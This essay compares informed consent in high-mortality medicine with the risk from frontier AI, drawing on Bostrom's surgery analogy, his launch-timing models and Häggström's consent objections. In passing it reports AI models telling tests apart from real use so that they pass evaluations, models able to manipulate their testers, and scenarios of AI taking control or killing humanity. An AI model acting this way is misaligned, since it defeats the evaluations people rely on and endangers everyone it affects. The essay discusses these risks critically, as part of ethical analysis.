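# Consent to High-Mortality Experimental Medicine and Its Lessons for Frontier AI Risk

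## Informed consent and the AI question

Informed consent is a competent person's permission for a doctor or researcher to treat or experiment on them. The person must understand the relevant facts and be free to refuse. Doctors seek it for ordinary operations, but it matters most when the patient has a high chance of dying, as in the early heart transplants or the first trials of new cancer drugs.

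People arguing about artificial intelligence have recently borrowed from this field. Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time and those that companies are building to surpass them. Many people who work on it think it could kill very large numbers of people, perhaps everyone. Some who favour pressing ahead use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. But a surgeon must first ask for the patient's consent, and people in medicine have argued for more than a century about what that request must include.

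### Where the doctrine came from

The legal basis for informed consent came from the law of battery. *Implementation of Common Rule Changes to the Informed Consent Form* describes two American cases from 1905, *Mohr v. Williams* and *Pratt v. Davis*, in which patients sued their surgeons for battery and the courts recognised a patient's right to control decisions about their own treatment. The phrase "informed consent" came later. Christopher Daugherty, whose account appears in Oncology NEWS International's *Beecher and Beyond*, found it in a 1947 letter from the US Atomic Energy Commission about radiation research on cancer patients, and dated its first use in law to a 1957 California case.

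In 1947, the American judges who had tried Nazi doctors for experiments on concentration-camp prisoners set out ten rules for research on people, known as *The Nuremberg Code*. The first makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Another forbids experiments when there is prior reason to believe that death or disabling injury will occur, except "perhaps" where the experimenting doctors are also subjects. The scientist in charge must also be ready to stop if he has good reason to think that continuing is likely to injure or kill the subject.

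Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthesiologist, showed that unethical research also happened outside Nazi camps. According to Harkness, Lederer and Wikler in *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research*, he described 18 unethical American studies to journalists in 1965, which infuriated his colleagues. One leading medical journal rejected a longer version, but another published it in 1966 with 22 examples. In one of them, doctors injected elderly, debilitated hospital patients with live cancer cells and told them only that they would receive "some cells". Beecher's article helped bring about federal rules that clearly required informed consent, though he did not much like the requirement. He doubted that fully informed consent was obtainable, and he trusted a conscientious investigator more than any committee.

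Public confidence in the conscientious investigator did not last. In 1972 a press report exposed the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers had followed untreated syphilis in some 400 poor Black men since 1932. *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research* recounts that the men did not know they had syphilis and that the researchers withheld penicillin after it became available. In 1974 Congress set up a national commission. The commission's 1979 statement of principles, the Belmont Report, remains the usual starting point for research ethics in the United States, and the US health department still publishes it as *Read the Belmont Report*.

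### What makes consent valid

Informed consent first requires competence, the ability to weigh the decision. If a person lacks it, for example because they are unconscious or a small child, someone else decides for them or doctors follow instructions they left earlier.

Disclosure is harder to define, because no one can be told everything. Nir Eyal, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, distinguishes three legal standards for how much a doctor must reveal: what the profession customarily reveals, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know given his own values. The Belmont commissioners thought the first two inadequate for research, because the profession may not yet have a common understanding on which to base a custom, and a volunteer may want to know much more than a patient who needs care. They suggested a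 "reasonable volunteer" standard, under which volunteers are told enough to decide whether to take part, knowing that the procedure is unnecessary for their care and perhaps not fully understood. Eyal notes that people can validly consent even when nobody yet knows the side effects, provided that they are unknown because the science is at an early stage and not because someone concealed information.

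A patient may sign an accurate consent form and still misunderstand the study. One well-known error is the therapeutic misconception, a participant's belief that the study is designed around their own medical needs. The commissioners held that the researcher's duty to check comprehension grows with the seriousness of the risk, and that a written test may sometimes be appropriate. Some philosophers argue that an investigator need only give a person a fair opportunity to understand, and that the consent is valid even if the person fails to do so.

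Consent must also be voluntary, which the Belmont Report takes to mean free of coercion and undue influence. Coercion is a threat of harm to make someone comply, and undue influence usually works through an excessive or improper offer. The commissioners admitted that nobody can state exactly where persuasion ends and undue influence begins.

Finally, the person may refuse, and may change his mind later. A research participant can leave at any point, which is unusual, since someone who sells a car or casts a vote cannot take it back the next day. To Eyal, this suggests that medical consent is meant to provide continuing control as well as a single authorisation. The Nuremberg judges allowed the subject to stop only when he had reached a state in which continuing seemed to him impossible. Under either rule, the right is useful only while stopping is still possible. A patient can drop out of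 a drug trial after the second dose, but withdrawing achieves little once a surgeon has removed the diseased organ.

### Treatment, research and the other conditions

The Belmont Report distinguishes treatment, which it calls "practice", from research. Treatment is intended solely to benefit an individual patient and has a reasonable expectation of success, while research tests a hypothesis to produce knowledge that applies beyond that patient. A procedure is not research merely because it is new, but the report says that radically new procedures should be formally studied early on and that any activity with an element of research should be reviewed. A first-of-its-kind operation on a dying man is therefore both treatment and research. Anyone who compares a new technology to surgery should specify whether they mean surgery as treatment, research, or both, because the safeguards differ.

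Consent is only one of several safeguards in research, and it comes late in the process. Before a researcher asks anyone to join a study, an independent ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, must approve it. The committee must find that the risks are no greater than the research requires and that the expected benefits to the participant and to society outweigh them, normally giving special weight to the participant's own interests. Where serious impairment is a real possibility, the commissioners wanted committees to be "extraordinarily insistent" on a justification. This would usually be a likely benefit to the participant, but in rare cases it could be that participation was clearly voluntary.

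Researchers must also choose participants fairly. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, poor ward patients bore most of the burden of experiments, while private patients received most of the improvements in care. It is wrong to recruit only poor, institutionalised or very sick people because they are available and easy to persuade, even if each of them signs a consent form.

These other conditions exist because a person can consent only on his own behalf. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* says that a competent adult who consents permits an act that would otherwise violate his rights. A patient's agreement, for example, makes lawful a surgical incision that would otherwise be an assault. But the patient cannot give up his neighbour's claim, so the commissioners told researchers to respect a person's choices unless those choices are clearly detrimental to others.

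Consent also doesn't make a bad plan good. In another of Beecher's cases, a mother consented to a transplant of melanoma from her dying daughter, in the hope that the mother's body would make antibodies that might help the girl. The daughter died the next day. The doctors removed the tumour after 24 days, and about a year later the mother died of melanoma that had spread from it. Her consent may well have been sincere and free, but it only gave the doctors permission, and they still needed a good reason. Conversely, a doctor who forces a transfusion on a competent Jehovah's Witness may save her life and still wrong her.

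### How large the AI risk is

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks; malfunctions, including loss of human control over a system; and systemic effects on work and human autonomy. The comparison with high-mortality medicine concerns the most extreme outcomes in the first two groups, where AI kills a great many people, or everyone, or permanently takes control of the future from humans. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities grow quickly but evidence about the risks arrives slowly, so policymakers may act too early on poor information or too late. Testing has also become less reliable, since models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A developer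 in that position cannot disclose the risk as a surgeon with a long case series can.

Surveys have estimated the risk from AI, but they asked different questions. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high figures. At the event in the paper's title, held at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was around 50%, which mostly shows how much the result depends on who attends.

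The most detailed recent exercise is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks within their competence, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as now, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

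On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nothing changes. They put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in AI systems and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With precautions, both estimates fell to 12%. The estimate for misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, fell by 8 points to 9%, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

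In these estimates, "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. A cyberattack that caused more than $100 billion in losses but killed nobody would qualify, so the 21.5% is not an estimate of extinction risk. Readers also can't add the 24 figures together, because the risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold, 800 million deaths in one case, produced probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030. The stricter definition explains part of the difference. The makeup of the panel may also contribute, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do.

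Some of the highest risk estimates come from inside the AI companies. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, wrote in a post that there was a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) relays the post from the BBC. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects his statement along with similar ones from his competitors.

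Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls predictions of imminent doom irresponsible. He grants that AI has done remarkable things in mathematics, but argues that present systems pursue objectives that people supply, and that no one has shown a machine sustaining its own improvement without human direction. If he is right, the case for a runaway superintelligence is much weaker, but AI could still lead to mass death in ways that do not require it to improve itself, such as by helping a person build a weapon. Expert estimates range from well under 1% to tens of percent, depending on the event, the period and the expert, and no current method can settle who is right. A surgeon this uncertain about an operation's death rate would at least have to disclose that uncertainty to the patient.

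### Who bears the risk and who decides

Saeri and colleagues also asked experts who is vulnerable to the risks of AI and who is responsible for addressing them. The experts rated the general public and AI users as highly to extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and developers of general-purpose AI as less vulnerable. They rated these developers and governments as the most responsible, and the public and users as less so. Yet Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management remains voluntary, which in practice leaves many of the decisions with the companies.

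The Nuremberg exception for experimenters who are also subjects does not help AI developers much, although they would die with everyone else in an extinction. The judges hedged that exception and kept the first rule, that every subject must agree, in force beside it. General awareness of the risk does not amount to agreement either. About two-thirds of respondents in a US poll saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), but asking people whether they see a danger does not establish whether they accept it.

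It is unclear whether medicine's consent rules apply to AI at all. Governments change traffic laws without seeking each citizen's consent, although the changes can cause or prevent many deaths. The Belmont commissioners saw this difficulty and expressly declined to make policy on "social experimentation", leaving it to a successor body. Medicine developed its consent doctrine for one patient and one doctor, so the doctrine gives no ready answer when a small number of companies may be exposing everyone alive to a risk of death without asking them or giving those who object a way to opt out.

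## The surgery analogy for superintelligence

The surgery analogy comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper in which Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive, given that it might kill them all. Many readers were surprised that he often favoured going fast, because he had spent much of his career warning about human extinction. The comparison with surgery is in the first sentence of the abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduced in February.

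### The patient who will die anyway

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom begins by replying that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and the rest of us will die within decades. He thinks a superintelligence that did what its makers intended could change this by curing diseases and restoring old people to youthful health, and that it might also help prevent wars and engineered pandemics.

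Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. He prefers this to other writers' comparison with Russian roulette because a person can stay safe by refusing to play, and Bostrom argues that humanity has no safe option. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. The operation carries a much higher risk of dying during surgery, but if he survives he gains many years in better health. Whether and when he should have it depends on how he feels about risk, how much he values later years, and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon become available. Bostrom holds that each of these has a parallel in the decision to launch superintelligence.

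Refusing to build superintelligence isn't safe either. Whether building it is a mistake depends on the chance that it kills everyone, what happens without it, and how much there is to gain. An estimate of 5% or 20% for that chance isn't enough to decide, just as a surgeon's death rate isn't enough to decide whether a patient should have the operation.

### A threshold of 97%

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, or about 1,400 years here.

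Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives a person a probability of 1 − x of having 1,400 years and a probability of x of having none, so the expected number of years is (1 − x) × 1,400. Never launching gives 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, or x < 0.971. On these assumptions, launching raises life expectancy if the chance of universal death is below about 97%.

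The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing turned out to be hard to stop, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the threshold would fall to one third. That is still about twice AI researchers' mean answer in the 2023 survey.

The general formula allows for any death rates and for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be positive numbers for how good a year of life is before and after. Life expectancy, adjusted for quality, is q₀/m₀ without a launch and (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ with one. Launching is better if

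x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. If it were ten times as good, the threshold would rise to 99.7%. Quality matters more when the gain in years is small. With only 20 extra years, doubling the quality of life raises the threshold from one third to two thirds.

The formula depends only on ratios, which makes the heart patient a less helpful comparison. A patient with six months left who would live 17.5 years if an operation succeeded has the same threshold as a healthy person with 40 years left who would live 1,400, because each would live 35 times as long. Yet few surgeons would offer the healthy person an operation that kills nine patients in ten. Surgeons usually justify a very dangerous operation by how soon the patient would die without it, whereas Bostrom's threshold is high mainly because the potential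 gain in lifespan is so large.

The benefit of superintelligence is also much less certain than that of a bypass. Surgeons know how long their surviving patients tend to live, but nobody has ever lived for 1,400 years. Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, and because he leaves out more radical possibilities such as copying minds onto computers. But the figure is conservative only if superintelligence can stop ageing and everyone alive gets the treatment. Because q₁ must be positive, the formula also cannot represent a future worse than death. A commenter on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper gave the example of a world in which a few people control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

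### When to operate

A patient may do better to wait for a better surgeon, and the rest of the paper is mostly about waiting. Bostrom supposes that safety research reduces the risk of a catastrophic launch by a fixed fraction g each year. If the risk today is p₀, the risk after t years is p₀(1 − g)ᵗ. But people keep dying at a rate of 2.5% a year. The expected remaining lifespan of someone alive today is then the years they can expect to live before the launch, plus 1,400 years multiplied by the chance that they survive until the launch and the chance that it succeeds.

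Maximising this gives a simple rule. Let r = −ln(1 − g), which is the continuous version of the yearly rate of safety progress. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

and if it is already lower than that, the best time is now. With safety improving by 10% a year, the rule says to launch once the risk is down to about 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, that takes eight months, and if it starts at 50%, a little over nine years. With progress of 50% a year, the launch point is about 3%. With progress of only 1% a year it is about 69%, because so many people would die while waiting for a small improvement.

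Very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch, because fast progress soon finishes the work and slow progress leaves little to wait for. The longest waits come when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but still worth waiting for. A 95% risk that falls by 1% a year calls for a wait of 31 years. (The published table has 14.3, a misprint that another commenter found by rerunning the model.) If the risk is 99% and never falls, the best choice is never to launch.

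The death rate of 2.5% overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, less than 1% of the world's population. The model uses a higher rate because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas real people die mostly when they are old. With safety improving by 10% a year, replacing 2.5% with 0.75% in the rule would lower the launch point from about 19% to about 6%. The right figure is probably in between, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

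Bostrom then changes how he values outcomes in the model. One change is discounting, which means giving less weight to a year of life the further off it is. At a fairly ordinary discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. In the simple choice between launching now and never, this lowers the threshold from 97% to about 44%.

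Another change is to account for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once, so an extra year probably matters more to someone with little time left than to someone with centuries. Bostrom represents this with a standard formula from economics and a value from studies of how people trade off length of life. Applied alone to the simple choice, this lowers the threshold only to about 93%. Those studies almost certainly didn't test how people feel about living for 1,400 years, so it is unclear how well the value applies to lives that long.

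The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times for many combinations of these assumptions. The table below shows the case where safety improves by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above and adds one.

| What the model counts | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
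| Adding a 3% discount rate | launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Adding life twice as good after launch | launch now | launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Adding risk aversion | launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait. A better quality of life after the launch shortens it, but only up to a point. Even if life were thousands of times better, people would still want to reach it alive, and waiting for a safer launch would sometimes be the best way to do so. None of the waits in the table is longer than 16 years, but in the bottom row, for starting risks of 20% or more, the launch in the model still carries an 18% to 21% chance that everyone dies.

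### A pause just before deployment

In the models so far, safety progress is steady, but Bostrom doubts it would be. Until a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once they have it, they can probe it in a confined setting and use its abilities to speed up their work. He therefore expects a burst of progress just after the system becomes available, then a slowdown once researchers have solved the easier problems.

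Bostrom uses illustrative rates, not measured ones, for how quickly the risk falls. It falls at a yearly rate of 70% for almost four months, then by 25% over the next year, by 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and by 2% a year after that. If superintelligence were ready today and the five-year rate were 5%, the best pause would be 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for a starting risk of 80%. After 1.3 years, a starting risk of 50% would still be about 26%. The shorter pause ends exactly when the 25% stage does, and the longer one ends exactly when the five-year stage does. The recommendation to pause briefly therefore follows from the assumption that most of the safety gains come early.

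The same assumption favours speed before the pause, a combination Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose that the system would normally arrive in ten years, that safety improves by 5% a year until then, and that the risk today is 20%. If developers could go as fast as they liked, the best policy in the model would be to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. A year's delay before the system exists means as many deaths as a year's delay afterwards, but it improves safety less.

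Bostrom also considers what tests could add. In this version the developer does not know how dangerous the system is, and starts by treating seven levels of risk between 1% and 99% as equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would therefore pass four times out of five. The best policy is to launch sooner after passes and wait longer after failures. In one scenario with a system available today, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. Tests would also help less if the system could recognise them and behave well while they lasted, and Bengio and colleagues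 report that models can increasingly do this.

The case for waiting also depends on what else might keep people alive. Bostrom considers a case in which other medical advances bring the death rate down to the 1,400-year level before launch. With a discount rate of 1.5% and a 50% risk, the best pause is then about 15 years. One commenter complained that he treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. A heart patient would want to hear about other treatments before agreeing to a bypass. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would favour waiting, but he said that longevity research had been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He also thinks that systems just short of superintelligence are more likely to raise the death rate than to lower it, for example by spreading the ability to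 make biological weapons, so more people would die during a long pause.

### The limits Bostrom sets himself

All these models are based on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. Bostrom contrasts this with an impersonal view, which also counts people who may never exist if humanity dies out. He leaves that analysis for later work, along with what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation. In a 2003 paper, he argued that on the impersonal view even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. He warns at the start of the forum version that finding the best date overall would require considering other important factors.

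Even a little concern for later generations changes the results considerably. The commenter who found the misprint also reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come after them. This delayed every launch by at least four years, and many by 10 to 20. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. If superintelligence can deliver such long lives, the living would give up only a modest share of their expected gain for a much safer launch.

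Bostrom also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. His models assume that someone can set the launch date, but nobody has that control, and attempts to slow AI down could backfire. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, drive the work into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, since such a pause ends by itself when someone catches up. He worries more about a government moratorium or an international prohibition, because each would need an enforcement system and might last too long.

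### Objections from the forum

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that the premises guarantee the conclusion. If one assumes that humanity should gamble almost anything on immortality for the present generation, and that only AI can provide it, then humanity should gamble on AI. He added that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of living forever, and that if they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago.

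Bostrom replied that the words "existing people" are in the paper's title and that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct, all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible and more complicated view, and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He did the same for the impersonal view in earlier papers. Another commenter defended him, arguing that most people do care mainly about themselves, their families and others now alive, and citing how they spend money and how few children they have.

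Habryka is right that the paper doesn't always state the conditions its claims depend on. For instance, it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without qualification. In the PDF it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while in the forum version this only "becomes plausible". But the premises settle less than he suggests, because someone who cares only about existing people can still reach very different answers depending on the discount rate, the pace of safety research and the chance of other medical advances.

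A commenter raised a different objection based on footnote 21, where Bostrom remarks that the probability of doom could be taken more generally as the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 3% of 1,400, or 42 years, which is more than 40. In the simple model, this launch is exactly as good as one with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would regard the first launch as an atrocity. Yet the second is worse to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the first leaves survivors who can have children.

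Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that launching at a 97% risk would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. The later models add some of what it leaves out. He also said that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected results are the same. A plan certain to kill part of the population would also produce extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead, which some people think is bad in itself. The commenter replied that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers, since launch in those models also happens while a substantial risk remains.

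Bostrom's reply preserves the model as a calculation, but he concedes that life expectancy alone doesn't determine what anyone is allowed to do. That also depends on how the deaths come about and who causes them. "Allowing" probably isn't the right word for everyone involved, either. A government that declines to ban AI allows a risk, but a company that builds a superintelligent system and switches it on imposes one, even if it hopes that nobody will die.

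### Whether the risk is worth taking and who may take it

The objection closest to medical ethics came from Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, who said the paper's analogy includes a patient but leaves out what the patient wants. People want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Quality-adjusted life years capture little of this. Kulveit said the analysis in effect lets a utilitarian social planner decide whether and when the patient has the operation. He also expected people to remember the surgery comparison as a vague argument for speed and forget its conditions, which Bostrom admitted was plausible.

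Bostrom addressed each preference. The paper does discuss concern for children, which favours waiting, but many people also love their ageing parents, which favours going faster. The wish that the world should not end belongs in the impersonal analysis he had put off. As for the wish to understand the world, most people already use devices they can't explain, and AI might help by explaining things better.

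He rejected the charge about the social planner. He wrote that the patient in the surgery example "presumably gets to make the final decision", but that someone else may still want to analyse the trade-offs to inform it. In the same way, one can work out how different choices about AI would affect various interests and values without taking a position on who should choose. He added that the processes that actually decide the matter would probably not be "morally optimal or maximally legitimate", so the main question might be how various people should try to nudge them.

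This reply separates two questions that the surgery analogy tends to conflate: whether a risk is worth taking, and who may take it. A surgeon can correctly calculate that an operation would lengthen a patient's life and still have no right to perform it if the patient refuses, and a patient can have every right to accept an operation whose risks outweigh its benefits. Bostrom's models address only the first question. Even if all his numbers were correct, and launching superintelligence were good for people on average, that would not give any company or government the authority to launch it.

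A surgeon can explain the odds to a single patient and ask for consent. In his models, Bostrom represents everyone alive as one average patient with 40 years left to live. He acknowledges that real people would want different launch dates, since the old and the sick generally gain more from an early launch than the young and healthy. Unlike a heart patient, who decides only for himself, whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone else too. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom does not discuss their consent in the paper.

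If the analysis is meant to inform the patient, as Bostrom says, then its medical equivalent would be disclosure, and by that standard it would need additions. A surgeon who quoted a survival benefit of 1,360 years would also have to say that no patient had yet received it, that the recommendation changes if the patient cares about his descendants, and that other treatments may be on the way.

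## The demand that people be asked first

Bostrom's models leave open who may decide that the patient undergoes the operation. The simplest answer is that nobody may gamble with another person's life without that person's consent. Most of us already accept this in small cases. A driver with passengers, for example, may not race a train to the crossing even if he feels sure of winning. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who criticized Bostrom's paper for leaving out consent, wants to hold AI companies to a similar rule, although he ended up defending a weaker version of it.

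### A taxi at a lifting bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks the reader to imagine a taxi ride with two close relatives. The bridge ahead has begun to rise for a ship, and the impatient driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. If each of them has 40 years left, a 1% chance of death shortens each person's expected life by nearly five months.

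Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5. Altman also had to weigh the benefit of a product useful to many millions of people against the chance that the AI would be able and inclined to take control of the world and perhaps kill everyone. But nobody knows the probability of disaster from GPT-5, far more is at stake, and the driver at least asks his passengers. Häggström thinks all these differences make Altman's duty of restraint greater than the driver's.

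The size of the stakes supports Häggström less clearly than the rest, because AI's possible benefits are also much larger than five minutes saved. Someone who accepts Bostrom's model would say that everyone in the taxi is fatally ill and the hospital is across the bridge. But Bostrom is judging the launch of superintelligence, while Häggström is judging a single model release, which the taxi analogy fits much better. One more release brings a somewhat better product, and the cure for ageing, if it ever comes, would come from a later system.

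The taxi example also doesn't isolate the question of consent, since the jump would be a stupid bet whoever made it. Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack and that saving five minutes would greatly improve her chances. She might well agree to the jump, but the other two would be risking their lives for her benefit, and few people would say the driver could jump without asking them. It is harder to say whether he may jump if they refuse, since ambulances speed through traffic every day without asking the pedestrians they endanger.

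Häggström finds a precedent in the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but the three who studied the question closely ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. The project went ahead anyway, though the people in charge did not know, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not ignite. Häggström compares this to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which judged the model "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own and called for more research. OpenAI released GPT-4, and later GPT-5, without a catastrophe, but it still may not have had the right to take the risk.

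### The Faust parameter

No one can insist on zero risk. If the driver proposed a manoeuvre with a fatal accident rate of 10⁻³⁰, Häggström would not object, because crossing a street is far more dangerous. The acceptable level must therefore lie somewhere above 10⁻³⁰. A one-in-a-million risk of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He doesn't treat the figure as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. If 10¹⁶ people are yet to be born, a conservative estimate of Bostrom's, the same risk amounts to 10 billion expected lives lost. Häggström sympathizes with the argument from future generations but now considers it an impractical detour, since the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act.

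The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction we would accept from continued AI development. His own was 2%. He argued that many other things threaten to wipe us out, and that the hope of AI saving us from them justifies a 2% risk. A 2% chance of 8 billion deaths is 160 million expected deaths, about as many as occur worldwide in two and a half years. Häggström declines to give his own number, saying only that it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He says developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy anything.

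Faust, however, risked his own soul. A person's Faust parameter describes the risk he is willing to take. A developer who acts on his own parameter imposes that risk on other people, who might accept much less or none.

Häggström also warns against using up the whole allowance on each new model. Aaronson's 2% covers AI development as a whole. If Altman may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, he may presumably take another with GPT-6, and his competitors may do the same with their models. If the risks are independent, humanity survives *n* releases with a probability of 0.98ⁿ. After 35 releases, the chance of catastrophe is

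1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 1 − 0.49 = 0.51.

To keep the total over 35 releases to 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the danger depended on one unknown fact, such as whether a training method that every company uses really works, the releases would mostly succeed or fail together, and the total might stay close to 2%. But later models are more capable, so the risk per release could easily rise. The total is not a forecast, but it matters for consent because someone who agrees to one 2% risk has not agreed to 35 of them. A developer would therefore have to ask about the whole programme.

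He would also have to ask well before public release, because some of the risk begins earlier. Companies test new models internally, and Häggström points out that a model skilled at manipulating people could be dangerous to the testers.

### One refusal among eight billion

In medicine, a patient's refusal is enough to prevent the treatment. Extending that right to everyone whom AI endangers would give each person on Earth a veto. Häggström writes that at first glance it seems immoral for Altman to risk Häggström's life without his informed consent. But he accepts an objection that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson made in 2006 about engineering projects. If every affected person has a veto, nobody can build anything that affects many people, and Häggström thinks the technological progress that has made us rich would stop. A procedure without a veto "leaves individuals without the right to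 opt out", and Hansson thinks it should not be called informed consent.

The arithmetic of unanimity is harsh even for popular proposals. Suppose that each person says yes with a probability of 99.9%, independently of everyone else. The chance that 1,000 people all say yes is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If each person independently has a one in 1,000 chance of refusing, the chance that 10,000 people all consent is about one in 22,000. Among 8 billion people, one would expect 8 million refusals, and the chance of none is effectively zero. For even odds of unanimity, each person's chance of refusing would have to be about one in 11.5 billion. Real people influence one another, so their answers aren't independent, and a village might well be unanimous, but the whole world would not be. The world also includes many small children, who cannot consent to anything.

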